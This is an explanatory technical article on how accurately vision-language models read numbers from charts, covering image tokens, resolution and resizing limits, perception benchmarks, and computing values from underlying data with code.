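# How precisely vision-language models read numbers from charts, and when to compute from the data instead

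## How a vision-language model reads a plot

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples, and people use them to read charts such as an outbreak curve from a PDF report or a screenshot of a monitoring dashboard. The answers often get the general shape right, but the numbers are less reliable because the model receives only a picture of the data and has to infer values and dates from positions in the picture.

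In one example from *CaTS-Bench* (Zhou, Yashwante and colleagues, 2025), LLaVA 1.6, an open model from early 2024, described a line plot of a yearly index of production inputs in El Salvador from 2009 to 2018. It correctly reported a general upward trend, but it put the index at 90.5 in 2009, a value that appears nowhere in the plot, and placed the peak in 2014. The index dipped in 2014 and peaked in 2017, at 102.48.

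LLaVA 1.6 is an old model, but newer models still make milder versions of the same error. *Chartography* (Garre, Mutty and colleagues, 2026) tested the leading models of July 2026 on charts from professional practice and found that they frequently picked the right curve but misjudged its position. In those cases, the models succeeded at what the paper calls semantic recognition (identifying what a chart shows and which curve matters) but failed at metric grounding (tying a number to a particular place on an axis).

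### From data to digits

The plotting software converts every number into a position. Suppose that on the El Salvador chart the tick for 95 lies at pixel row 400 and the tick for 105 at row 200, counting rows from the top of the image. Each index point then takes up 20 rows. The 2017 value, 102.48, is 7.48 points above 95, so it belongs at row 400 − 7.48 × 20 = 250.4, and the software draws a line a few pixels thick through that height. The model's input contains the coloured pixels of that line and the tick labels, which are also pixels, but not the number 102.48.

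Next, preprocessing software resizes the image to dimensions the model accepts and cuts it into small square patches. Resizing can blur thin lines and small print. A neural network called the vision encoder then turns the patches into vectors (lists of numbers). Its layers also pass information between patches, so the vector for a patch at the top of a bar can include information about the rest of the chart.

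*Multimodal Information Fusion for Chart Understanding* (Yi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces this design to two earlier systems, the Vision Transformer and CLIP. CLIP's training aligns the representation of an image with the representation of its description. This works well for learning to tell a chart from a photo of a cat, and perhaps a rising line from a falling one, but descriptions rarely distinguish a bar of height 41 from one of height 42. Zhou and colleagues similarly suggest that training suited to recognising objects is a poor fit for plots.

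An adapter then converts the vectors into the format that the language part of the model uses. Each converted vector is called an image token and stands for a small square of the image. In the tests in *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (Niu, Zhu and Che, 2026), Qwen2.5-VL represented a whole bar chart as a grid of 48 by 48 image tokens. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways that models then use the tokens. LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3 put them into the prompt, alongside the words of the question. LLaMA-3.2 keeps them outside the prompt, and its language layers access them through cross-attention. InternVL3 also encodes four higher-resolution crops of the image, so that small features get more vectors.

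Finally the language part writes the answer, one text token at a time. A text token may be a word, a piece of a word or a few digits. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the image, the question and whatever it has already written. The probability of a complete number $a$, made up of tokens $a_1, \dots, a_T$, is therefore a product:

$$P(a \mid \text{image, question}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid \text{image, question}, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

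No program in this chain subtracts one pixel row from another. If the model interpolates between ticks, it does so inside its layers, in whatever form training produced. The usual training objective helps little because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, it treats number tokens like any other text. It has no built-in way to score 101 as a better answer than 90 when the correct value is 102. The output also has no error bar, so "102.5" looks the same whether or not the image supports that much precision.

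### The steps in reading one value

A vision-language model needs five steps to answer a question such as "What was the index for El Salvador in 2017?" from the image of a chart that shows several countries.

1. Find the series. The legend ties the name in the question to a colour, a marker or a line style.
2. Find the mark. The labels on the horizontal axis narrow the series down to one point or bar.
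3. Project the mark onto the value axis, to see which two ticks it falls between. Where a chart has two value axes, this includes choosing the right one.
4. Interpolate between those ticks.
5. Write the number, with a sensible unit and rounding.

Interpolation has an exact form. If the ticks $v_1$ and $v_2$ lie at pixel rows $p_1$ and $p_2$, a mark at row $p$ has the value

$$v = v_1 + \frac{p - p_1}{p_2 - p_1}\,(v_2 - v_1)$$

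A reader who places the El Salvador peak at row 250 gets 95 + (150/200) × 10 = 102.5. The true value is 102.48, so rounding to a whole pixel row causes an error of 0.02. The formula works only for evenly spaced scales. On a logarithmic axis, a mark halfway between 10 and 100 represents about 31.6, but a reader who treats the axis as linear will answer 55. Garre and colleagues list this mistake among the likely causes of the misreadings they saw, along with choosing the wrong tick interval and rounding to a nearby printed label.

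Any of the steps can fail while the others succeed. In *Do MLLMs See What We See?*, Duan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) sorted 309 wrong answers from four models, including GPT-5, by type of error. They distinguish misreading the right mark (answering 40 when it lines up with 50) from picking the wrong bar or segment. They also found models that read two values correctly, such as 79 and 60, and then concluded that the first was smaller. A wrong number alone seldom reveals which error occurred, because reading the wrong bar also gives a plausible value.

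People who digitise charts by hand go through much the same steps explicitly. For *EpiCurveBench* (Berkane and Majumder, 2026), annotators marked two known reference points on each axis of an epidemic curve and clicked on every visible data point. Arithmetic then converted the clicks to values. *SALSA* (2026), a program for summarising scientific literature, automates the same procedure. One component finds the axes and tick labels and calibrates pixels against values, and another traces the plotted lines and matches them to the legend. A user who notices a wrong axis limit or a swapped label can correct it. The program can instead pass the figure to a vision-language model, but the user then has no intermediate results to correct. Asking a model to write out its steps produces more text and doesn't guarantee that the final number came from them.

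### Printed values and unlabelled charts

Some charts print each value next to its mark, so the reader only has to find the right number and copy it, which is text recognition. When the values aren't printed, the reader has to estimate them against the axes, which is measurement. *Data Verbalisation* (2025) shows the difference on a simple bar chart. If the bars have numbers printed on them, the reader can recover the original data exactly. Without those numbers, the reader can estimate the values from the bar heights and tick labels. If the tick labels are also missing, the reader can judge only relative sizes, such as one bar being twice as tall as another.

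Reading an unlabelled chart still requires some text recognition, for the ticks and the legend, but text recognition alone is not enough. For this reason, *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* (2025) builds its test only from such charts.

The two kinds of chart also need different standards of correctness. The reading error is the difference between the value a model reports and the value in the plot, and the tolerance is the largest reading error that a test still counts as correct. *ParseBench-2* (2026), a test of document reading, gives the example of a model that answers 420 where the true value is 412.5, an error of 1.8%. If the chart prints 412.5 above the bar, the model has miscopied a number and loses marks, but if the chart prints no values, 420 is a decent estimate and earns full credit.

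Many charts label only some of their values, such as a line chart that prints only its latest value. Some unlabelled charts are also easier to read because their values fall exactly on ticks. Tartaglini and colleagues placed all their data points at whole numbers on axes with a tick at every whole number, so reading a position meant picking the right tick, without interpolating. A good score on a chart like that is weak evidence that a model can read values between ticks.

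### A picture, a column of text, or a calculation

So far the model has had only an image of the plot. The numbers behind the plot often exist in a spreadsheet or monitoring database, and there are two quite different ways to use them.

One way to give the model the numbers is to write them into the prompt as text, for example as a list of timestamps and values. This is called serialised data. The model can then copy the exact digits instead of measuring them from the plot. The language part still has to predict tokens for anything beyond copying, such as finding the maximum, taking an average or counting the values above a limit. Zhou and colleagues tried this with the El Salvador series, giving LLaVA 1.6 the numbers as well as the plot. In its new description, the model gave the peak's exact value, 102.48, but wrongly dated it to 2018. It also moved the 2014 dip to 2016.

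Long series can contain too many values to fit in a model's input as text. Xie, Cohen and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit in *ARFBench*, which uses 142 series from real software failures, with 5.38 million data points in total. Anyone who serialises that much data has to drop some of the values first.

The other way is to run a numeric tool, such as code, a database query or a statistical routine, on the stored numbers. For example, the model writes a line of Python that finds the maximum and its date, a computer runs it, and the model reports the result. A version of QwenVL that Zhou and colleagues tested works roughly this way. The model can still make mistakes, but of a different kind, such as using the wrong column or time window, or computing a mean instead of a median. A person can find these mistakes in the code, correct them and run it again.

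Using a numeric tool differs from reading serialised data in that a program does the arithmetic. The two are easy to confuse because the model has the data in both cases. A chat product that pastes a spreadsheet into the prompt can look just like one that loads the spreadsheet into Python.

Not every use of code counts as a numeric tool. Berkane and Majumder let models run Python to crop and enlarge parts of a chart, but the models still had to read the values from the image. Table extraction, which means recovering the full data table behind a chart from its image, has a similar limitation. Code can average the extracted values exactly, but the values themselves are estimates. If one of ten readings is too high by 2 and the rest are correct, the average is too high by 0.2.

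### What the question asks for

The precision an answer needs depends on the question. *Do LLMs Have Visualization Literacy?* (2025) uses a line chart of 2015 oil prices, with questions about the price in February, the month with the lowest price, the range over the year and the trend in the second half. The trend question needs hardly any precision, but the others need it in different ways.

Precise measurement means stating the value of a given mark to within a tolerance. In one task from Garre and colleagues, a model has to read the median height of a four-year-old girl from a growth chart. The accepted answers run from 100 to 101 cm, but one model followed the correct curve and answered 101.5. A reasonable tolerance varies a lot from chart to chart. On a contour map of wind speeds, an answer anywhere from 140 to 150 miles per hour may be as good as the figure allows.

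A threshold judgement is a decision whether a value lies above or below a stated limit. Engineers make such judgements on control charts, which plot successive measurements from a production process together with an upper and a lower limit. In the simplest case they only need to see which side of the line each point is on. If the true value is $v$, the limit is $L$ and the reading error is $e$, the judgement is bound to be right as long as $|e| < |v - L|$. For the El Salvador peak of 102.48, the question whether the index passed 100 leaves room for an error of more than two points. The question whether it passed 102 leaves room for less than half a point. So a threshold judgement can be far easier than a measurement or just as hard, depending on the margin. (If nobody has drawn the limit on the chart, the reader also has to place it correctly on the axis.)

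Timestamp location means giving the exact time of an event in a series. For example, Xie and colleagues ask when an anomaly began on a plot of delays in 25 message queues in Kafka, a system that passes messages between programs. The correct answer is 07:20 on 18 March 2025, when one line starts to climb. The reader has to recognise the event and then locate it on the time axis, and succeeding at one of these steps doesn't guarantee succeeding at the other. In one case from *TSQueryBench* (2026), a model correctly stated that a series of 100 points became less variable partway through, but put the change at point 34 instead of around point 45.

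A model can also read the values correctly but assign them to the wrong times. Berkane and Majumder show an epidemic curve from which GPT-5.2 extracted the right case counts but shifted them all by one day. Some events are also hard to date because people disagree about where they begin. The highest point of a series has a definite date, but the start of an anomaly depends on what counts as abnormal. Xie and colleagues avoid this problem by offering a few candidate times and accepting the closest one.

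## How much numerical detail a rendered plot can carry

The precision that any of these questions can get depends first on the image. If the area between the axes is $H$ pixels high and $W$ pixels wide, and a linear value axis runs from $v_{\min}$ to $v_{\max}$ over a time span $T$, then one pixel stands for

$$\Delta v = \frac{v_{\max} - v_{\min}}{H} \quad \text{units and} \quad \Delta t = \frac{T}{W} \quad \text{of time.}$$

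Suppose a sensor takes a reading every minute for a week, and someone plots the 10,080 readings on an axis from 0 to 100 in an area 1,000 pixels wide and 700 high. Each pixel is 100/700 ≈ 0.14 units high and about 10 minutes wide. An image token that covers 28 by 28 pixels, a common size, spans 4 units and 4.7 hours. A reader who finds the right pixel row and takes its middle is off by at most half a pixel, or 0.07 units. So the plot supports an answer like "72.3", but a second decimal place would be doubtful.

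The values 72.31 and 72.34 differ by 0.03 units, which is about a fifth of a pixel at this scale. Their exact positions are 193.83 and 193.62 pixels below the top of the plot area. Software that rounds to whole pixels draws both at 194, so the two images are identical and no model can tell them apart.

Most plotting software avoids this rounding through anti-aliasing, shading each pixel according to how much of it the line covers. If a black line two pixels thick is drawn on a white background, its upper edge lies at 192.83 for the first value and 192.62 for the second. The line covers 17% of the topmost pixel row it touches for the first value and 38% for the second, so that row is visibly darker for the second. For a long flat line, the image therefore still records the difference of a fifth of a pixel as a shade of grey. This difference is easily lost, because resizing blends neighbouring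 shades and JPEG compression changes them.

Line thickness has a limited effect on precision, because a reader can find the centre of a thick line from its two edges. But a two-pixel line covers 0.29 units, so reading its top edge instead of its centre adds an error of 0.14. Two series less than 0.29 units apart partly overlap.

Time is the bigger problem in this plot. Ten readings share each pixel column, and the line that joins them collapses into a vertical stroke from the lowest to the highest. If nine of the ten readings are 40 and one is 72, the stroke runs from 40 to 72 and the average is 43.2. If nine are 72 and one is 40, the average is 68.8, but the stroke is practically the same. The extremes survive, while the average and the order of the readings are lost. Someone who wants to know how many minutes the sensor spent above 70 can't learn from that column whether the answer is one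 or nine. (Some dashboards average or thin the readings before drawing them, and then even the extremes can disappear.)

### Axis ranges and zooming

A poorly chosen axis range can reduce precision more than a small image does. If one faulty reading of 1,000 extends the week plot's axis to 0 to 1,000, each pixel represents 1.4 units, and ordinary readings between 40 and 60 fit within 14 pixel rows.

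On a logarithmic axis, each pixel stands for a fixed ratio. If the axis runs from 1 to 10,000 over 700 pixels, every factor of ten gets 175 pixels, and moving up one pixel multiplies the value by $10^{1/175}$, an increase of about 1.3%. That is 0.07 units at a value of 5 and 66 units at a value of 5,000. A linear axis over the same range would give 14 units per pixel everywhere, so the logarithmic axis is more precise only for values below about 1,100.

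Anyone who has the data can redraw the plot with narrower axis ranges. A plot of six hours on an axis from 70 to 75, at the same size in pixels, has 0.007 units and 22 seconds per pixel. The values 72.31 and 72.34 are now four pixels apart, and consecutive readings are almost three pixel columns apart. However, the week now takes 28 plots, and readings outside the axis range don't appear.

Enlarging a finished image is also called zooming, but it can't bring back the ten separate readings in a column or a difference that rounding has removed, because the software computes the new pixels from the old ones. At most it makes the remaining detail easier for the model to use, and it doesn't do that reliably. Schild and de Melo (2026), in *Can't Find Waldo*, enlarged the images for 1,000 questions from five benchmarks, one of them about charts from scientific papers. Several models did better at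 1.5 times the original size but got worse as the images grew further, and others got worse from the first enlargement. The models were mostly open ones from 2023 to 2025, such as LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL.

### What happens to the image before the model gets it

All these figures assume that the model receives the image at full size, but services often shrink large images first. The companies' current documentation gives most of the rules. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, Claude models from version 4.7 on accept up to 2,576 pixels on the long side and up to 4,784 image tokens, each covering 28 by 28 pixels. Older Claude models are limited to 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens. OpenAI counts in patches of 32 by 32 pixels. By default, GPT-6 Astra receives practically any image at its original size, but the service rejects images of more than 30,000 patches. The "high" setting preserves less detail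 than the default because the service shrinks images to at most 2,500 patches.

Google's *Media resolution* gives a default of 1,120 tokens per image for Gemini 3. Google doesn't disclose how many pixels a token covers, so *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) estimated it from reading tests. Gemini 3.8 Flash behaved as if the service had shrunk large images to a long side of about 2,300 to 2,600 pixels, though Vohra and Xu caution that these figures may be too high.

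Suppose the week plot, still 1,000 by 700 pixels, is one panel in a dashboard screenshot of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels. The table shows what one pixel of the plot represents after the service resizes the screenshot.

| Model and setting | Size the model receives | One pixel of the week plot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 3,840 × 2,160 | 0.14 units, 10 minutes |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,576 × 1,449 | 0.21 units, 15 minutes |
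| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default (estimate) | 2,300 to 2,600 wide | 0.21 to 0.24 units, 15 to 17 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | about 2,105 × 1,184 | 0.26 units, 18 minutes |
| Older Claude models | 1,456 × 819 | 0.38 units, 27 minutes |

So the same screenshot can lose nearly two thirds of its resolution in each direction, depending on the model, and the user sees no sign of it. Images within the pixel limit can also shrink if they need too many tokens. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of an A4 page scanned at 1,075 by 1,520 pixels. Both sides are below the older limit of 1,568 pixels, but the page would need 2,145 tokens, so the service reduces it to 924 by 1,307.

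Shrinking a chart can also make its tick labels unreadable, which leaves the chart without a usable scale. To measure how small text can get, Vohra and Xu printed random five-character codes in ten sizes on plain grey images and gave them to seven models from 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. On the smallest images, which no service shrinks, the models needed letters 4 to 6 pixels tall to read half the codes correctly. On images 8,000 pixels wide, Sonnet 5.5 needed letters 12 pixels tall, or 21 pixels when the researchers applied the limits of the older Claude models.

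In the dashboard screenshot, tick labels 10 pixels tall would shrink to 6.7 pixels under Claude's current limits, which is legible. Under the older limits they would shrink to 3.8 pixels, a little below the smallest size that Sonnet 5.5 could read half the time. Tick labels are easier to read than random codes because a model that can read 20 and 60 can guess the 40 between them, but measurements based on a guessed scale are less reliable.

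Models don't always report that a detail has been lost. In the eye exam, they rarely reported reading codes that were far too small, but they did worse when Vohra and Xu asked 601 questions about small objects in large photos. When the detail was lost, the Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer in 43% to 48% of cases, against 5% to 9% for the Claude models. Nobody has run the same test on charts, where a plausible number is always easy to produce.

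The simplest protection against shrinking is to crop the screenshot to the plot before sending it. A crop of 1,000 by 700 pixels uses only 900 of Claude's tokens and fits within every limit in the table, so the model gets all the plot detail in the screenshot. Developers can also set Anthropic's interface to reject an oversized image with an error instead of silently shrinking it.

### Tests that change only the resolution

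If pixels were the main limit on accuracy, a sharper plot of the same data should produce much better answers. Gwiazda, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TimeSeriesExamAgent* with 197 multiple-choice questions about recordings from a database of irregular heartbeats. They drew each recording at 25, 50 and 100 dots per inch. The 100-dpi version is four times as wide and high in pixels as the 25-dpi version, so each pixel covers a quarter of the voltage and a quarter of the time. Random guessing would score 25%.

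| Model | 25 dots per inch | 50 dots per inch | 100 dots per inch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 31.0% | 41.6% | 44.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (2025) | 39.1% | 41.1% | 44.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 44.7% | 49.7% | 49.2% |

GPT-4o gained about ten points from the first doubling in resolution. In one case it declined to identify a heartbeat pattern at 25 dots per inch and named it correctly at 100. The other changes are small. With 197 questions, each score has a margin of error of about seven points either way, and GPT-4o's 2.6-point gain from the second doubling amounts to five questions. Gwiazda and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to multi-step reasoning or implicit calculations. That fits the scores, but the test provides little evidence about how well models read values. Its questions are about what kind of heartbeat a curve shows, and people can often recognise a shape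 without being able to measure it.

Other tests show a similar pattern, in which accuracy barely changes as images shrink and then drops. *MM-OptBench* (2026) has models set up optimisation problems from material that includes images. Three models averaged 16.1% accuracy with full-size images, 16.8% with images shrunk to 80% of their width and height, and 15.6% at 60%. Their average then fell to 11.0% at 40% and 2.4% at 20%, presumably because the text or symbols became too small to make out.

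How soon accuracy drops as an image shrinks depends on what the model has to judge. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) tested models on the typography of text in images. At a quarter of the original size, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash still named the text's colour correctly more than 97% of the time, but did no better than chance on font size. GPT-5.2 also fell to chance on font size when the image was doubled in size, although enlarging it removed no detail. Reading a chart requires both kinds of judgement, because matching a line to the legend depends on colour and reading its value depends on distances. A model may therefore pick the right line in a shrunken chart and still misjudge its height.

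The shape of the image can matter too. Schild and de Melo placed images on a larger white canvas without changing the content's pixels. Extending the canvas in both directions lowered accuracy by at most about 10%. Extending it in only one direction lowered accuracy by 5% to 18%, even though the result contained fewer tokens. They conclude that very long or very tall images disrupt how these models track position. Time series are often plotted as long, flat strips, so this might be a reason to split them into several plots, although the experiment didn't test such strips directly.

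### Whether the image token is the limit

In the week plot, one image token spans 4 units, but the model may be able to read values more finely than that. The language part receives one vector per square instead of the pixels inside it. Each vector consists of thousands of numbers, which can encode where in the square the line lies as well as whether it passes through. For example, a bar that fills the lower quarter of a square can produce a different vector from one that fills the lower half.

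Niu and colleagues collected data that can be used to check this, though they had a different purpose. They asked two models from 2025 for the exact heights of bars on unlabelled charts, where every value was a whole number. Only exact answers counted as correct. Over 5,932 questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 97.6% of the time and InternVL3.5-8B 97.3%. In both models, each image token covers 28 by 28 pixels.

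In these charts, the plot area takes up 70% of the image height, and the vertical axis runs from 0 to a maximum between 25 and 60. Qwen received images 1,344 pixels high, so its plot area was 941 pixels high and one unit took up between 941/60 ≈ 16 and 941/25 ≈ 38 pixels. A token therefore covered between 0.7 and 1.8 units. Because this is close to the spacing between whole numbers, we can conclude little from Qwen's score.

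InternVL is the better test because it received the same charts at only 448 pixels high. The plot area was 314 pixels high and one unit took up 5.2 to 12.5 pixels, so each token covered 2.2 to 5.4 units. If the tokens had recorded only which square the top of the bar fell in, the model would have had to guess among two to five whole numbers and been right less than half the time. It was right 97% of the time, so it must have had access to the position within the square.

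To get the right whole number, InternVL had to place the top of the bar to within half a unit, which is 2.6 pixels on the charts with the longest axes. In the week plot, the same pixel accuracy would give an error of up to 0.37 units, about a tenth of what a token spans. That is probably too optimistic for a noisy line, because the bars had broad flat tops on a plain background, and the prompt asked for a whole number, so a slightly wrong estimate could still round to the right answer.

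Small text leads to the same conclusion. Sonnet 5.5 could read letters as small as 4.2 pixels tall, about 0.15 of the height of a token. Recognising a letter and measuring a height are different tasks, but both need detail from inside the square that a token covers.

The grid still makes the task harder. Schild and de Melo point out that moving an image by a few pixels changes which features fall across the boundary between two patches, which can change a model's answer. OpenAI also lists precise spatial localisation as a weakness of its models, and Anthropic describes the coordinates Claude gives as approximate.

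Another result from Niu and colleagues suggests that much of the difficulty is unrelated to how many pixels each unit gets. They doubled every number on the value axis without moving the bars, so a bar that had marked 20 now marked 40. Qwen's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 72.1% and InternVL's from 97.3% to 85.2%. Each unit now took up half as many pixels, but for Qwen that was still 8 to 19 pixels, more than InternVL had when it got 97% of the original charts right. Since the bars hadn't moved, Qwen's extra errors more likely came from reading the new scale or from interpolating between ticks that were now 10 or 20 units apart.

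## Experiments on telling nearby values and shapes apart

Resolution explains only part of the errors, so researchers have also varied how close together or how similar two marks are. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) introduced BlindTest, a set of seven tasks built from simple lines, circles, squares and letters. Four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) averaged 58%, while the researchers expected people to score 100%.

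In the task closest to reading a chart, models counted how many times a red line and a blue line, each with one bend, crossed. The answer was zero, one or two, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 75%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 67%, Claude 3 Sonnet 43% and GPT-4o 42%, and the models tended to do worse when the lines were closer together. Yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 90.8% on ChartQA, a popular test of questions about charts.

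Another task showed two filled circles of equal size. The distance between their edges ranged from an overlap of a quarter of the diameter to a gap of half the diameter, in steps of 5%. The models had to say whether the circles touched, or whether they overlapped. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest, at 94%, and GPT-4o lowest, at 76%. Most errors came when the circles just touched or had a gap of 5% or 10%, though GPT-4o sometimes failed even at the widest gap. GPT-4o scored only 10 points more than the 66% a model would have scored by always answering "no", which was correct in about two thirds of cases.

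A 5% gap between circles ranges from about 3 pixels wide for the smallest circles in the smallest images to 14 pixels for the largest circles in the largest images. Accuracy hardly depended on image size, so a shortage of pixels is unlikely to have caused the errors. The vision encoders in two small open models also preserved the detail, since a simple classifier trained on each encoder's vectors solved both tasks almost perfectly.

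More space between the marks usually helped. When Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues drew a red oval around one letter of a word, the models often named the letter next to it. When the oval was around the "n" in "Acknowledgement", Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered "t" 27% of the time. With three spaces between letters, it named the right letter in 95% of images. Its accuracy at counting circles also rose, from 66% when they overlapped to 100% when they were apart. Gemini 1.5 Pro didn't benefit in the same way. When it miscounted six or more circles, it nearly always answered "five", probably because the arrangement resembled the Olympic rings.

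Newer models do much better. Alibaba's AI team, Qwen, published BlindTest scores in 2026 alongside its Qwen3.5 models. GPT-5-mini got 75.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 85.5% and three Qwen3.5 models got about 97%. These are averages over all spacings, so they don't rule out failures at the narrowest gaps. The test has also been public since 2024, and developers can easily generate similar images for training.

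### How well people judge marks, and whether models do better

Researchers have measured people's errors on similar tasks for decades. In 1984 the statisticians William Cleveland and Robert McGill asked 51 people to estimate what percentage a smaller mark in a chart was of a larger one. In one experiment, each chart showed five numbers that added up to 100, either as bars or as slices of a pie. Viewers could compare bars by the positions of their tops but had to compare slices by their angles.

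The other experiment used grouped and stacked bar charts with two marked pieces. If both pieces start from the same baseline, the viewer can again compare positions. If they start at different heights, as the upper segments of stacked bars do, the viewer has to compare lengths. Cleveland and McGill scored each answer with a logarithm:

$$\text{score} = \log_2\left(|\text{judged percentage} - \text{true percentage}| + \tfrac{1}{8}\right)$$

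Lower scores are better, and each additional point means roughly double the error. Adding 1/8 to the error avoids taking the logarithm of zero, which is undefined, and gives a perfect answer a score of −3.

Nguyen, Maeda and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating ‘Graphical Perception’ with Multimodal LLMs*, repeated these experiments with models and listed the human scores for comparison. People averaged 1.035 on bars and 2.05 on pies, or typical errors of 1.9 and 4.0 percentage points. On grouped and stacked bars, their typical errors ranged from 2.5 to 6.5 points, depending on the type of chart. Jeffrey Heer and Michael Bostock repeated the grouped and stacked bar experiment online in 2010 with 50 people and got errors of 2.3 to 4.6 points.

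The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision, Llama 3.2 Vision, and versions of Llama that the researchers fine-tuned (trained further) on 5,000 images per task. All scored between about −2.5 and −1.5 on the bars and pies. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models beat people on all these charts.

That conclusion is probably wrong, because the human and model scores seem to be on different scales. The prompts asked the models for answers between 0 and 1, and most of the average errors in the paper lie between 0.06 and 0.29. If those are fractions, they equal 6 to 29 percentage points, several times the human error. They almost certainly aren't percentage points already, because the images were only 100 pixels high. One pixel was therefore worth at least one point, and an error of 0.06 points would be a small fraction of a pixel. The formula also can't compare people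 and models fairly if their errors are on different scales. The worst possible answer between 0 and 1 has an error of 1 and scores $\log_2(1.125) = 0.17$, which would still count as better than the human score of 1.035.

Similar doubts apply to the rest of the comparison. In the tests of judging a single angle, area or volume, people did better than the fine-tuned models. But the fine-tuned models' average error on area was 1,816, which can't be a percentage either. In a test with pairs of bars, the models scored between 1.0 and 1.9, and people scored 3.4 when each bar had a frame around it and 4.0 when it didn't. The models' lower scores may mean they were more accurate than people, if both sets of scores use the same unit. The frame gives the viewer a second length to compare, the white space above the bar, and it slightly helped the models too.

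The last test came closest to measuring how small a change a model can notice. Nguyen and colleagues added 1 to 10 dots to a cloud of 10, 100 or 1,000 and asked how many were new. According to Weber's law, the smallest change people notice grows in proportion to the starting amount, so they easily see ten extra dots among ten but not among a thousand. The fine-tuned models were off by 3.1 to 3.2 dots on average, whatever the size of the cloud. If every number from 1 to 10 was equally likely, random answers would be off by 3.3 dots on average, and always answering 5 would be off by 2.5. The models were therefore probably guessing, even though they scored better than people did.

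Comparisons among the models don't depend on the human scale, and they show that fine-tuning helped unevenly. On bar charts, it cut Llama's average error from 28 points to 6, the lowest of any model. On pie charts, it cut the average error from 28 points to 18, but the logarithmic score got worse. On grouped and stacked bars, the fine-tuned models did worse than all four models that weren't fine-tuned. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues also had limited success when they fine-tuned a small open model called Bunny on up to 100,000 pictures of two circles. Its accuracy never rose above 37%, and more pictures didn't help.

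### Comparing two marks without reading either

A model doesn't need to know the value of either bar to see which one is taller. Suppose a reader turns the height $h$ of a mark into a value by using an assumed zero point $a$ and an assumed scale $b$, and makes a small error $e$ in locating the mark. The reading is then $\hat{v} = a + bh + e$. For two marks on the same axis, the difference between the readings is

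$$\hat{v}_1 - \hat{v}_2 = b\,(h_1 - h_2) + (e_1 - e_2)$$

Misplacing the zero point doesn't affect the difference between two marks on the same axis, because it shifts both readings equally. For example, a reader who places the whole axis 10 units too low reads bars of 41 and 47 as 51 and 57, so both values are wrong but the difference is still 6. A wrong scale changes the size of the difference but not which mark is higher.

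Telling two things apart (discrimination) is a different ability from stating how large one of them is (estimation). Judging percentages, as viewers did in Cleveland and McGill's experiment, falls somewhere in between, because a viewer needs the baseline to judge a ratio but can ignore the tick labels.

In *EncQA*, Mukherjee and Ren (2025) tested both abilities on similar charts. They wrote 2,250 questions about 2,076 simple charts and gave them to nine models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and several smaller open models. The charts represent data in six ways, called visual encodings: position, length, area, colour lightness, hue and shape. The eight tasks include reading a value, finding the largest mark, computing an average and judging whether two variables are correlated.

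Mukherjee and Ren also went through the 1,250 human-written test questions in ChartQA and found that a model could answer 81% of them from text in the image. This may explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored so well on ChartQA but still miscounted crossing lines.

The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on four of the tasks. Numerical answers counted as correct if they were within 5% of the true value.

| Task | Length | Position | Area | Lightness |
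|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the largest or smallest mark | 99% | 93% | 96% | 100% |
| Say which of two charts has the higher average | 98% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| State the value of one mark | 38% | 54% | 20% | 16% |
| State the average of one chart | 40% | 26% | 16% | 16% |

GPT-4o almost always identified the longest bar but usually got its length wrong. Its estimates were poor even by the modest standard of answering "50" every time. Mukherjee and Ren drew the values from a bell curve centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 5, so with five marks per chart, that answer would be right for about 38% of single values and 74% of averages.

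Still, the gap between comparing and estimating is partly due to the wider margin for error in the comparisons. The two charts in a comparison had averages of around 50 and 70, whereas an estimate had to be within about 2.5 units. A model could get the comparisons right by making poor estimates of both averages and subtracting them.

If GPT-4o's errors on bar lengths followed a bell curve centred on zero, a 40% success rate would imply a standard deviation of about 4.8 units. Two independent readings with errors of that size would put the charts in the right order more than 99% of the time. By this rough calculation, GPT-4o could score 98% on bars by reading each chart separately, so the score is no evidence of a separate ability to compare.

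For area and lightness, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 12 units and predicts 87% correct comparisons. GPT-4o got all 75 right, which suggests that it compared the marks directly or that its errors on the two charts cancelled. For position, the calculation predicts 97%, but GPT-4o got 70%. So a model's estimates don't reliably predict how well it compares values, and the prediction can be too low or too high.

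### Which encodings are hard, and whether larger models help

Reading a value from area or lightness requires a legend, and every model for which Mukherjee and Ren give detailed results did worse on these encodings than on length and position. Between length and position, GPT-4o did better with position, while InternVL2-26B did better with length (72% against 48%).

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Graphical Perception in Large Multimodal Models*, drew the same data in different ways and averaged GPT-4o's accuracy over ten tasks. It scored 41% when only position represented the values, 23% for size, 21% for colour and 18% for length. It scored 53% with ordinary bars, which combine position, length and size. When they also shaded each bar according to its value, accuracy fell to 28%, even though the shading only repeated the height. Zhang and colleagues take this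 as a sign that models have learned familiar types of chart and can't combine the basic elements freely.

Accuracy in judging the relationship between two variables also depended on the type of chart. Mukherjee and Ren used correlations of about 0.1 and 0.9, which are easy to tell apart in a scatterplot. GPT-4o got 96% right with scatterplots but 51% with bars, about the same as the 50% expected from guessing.

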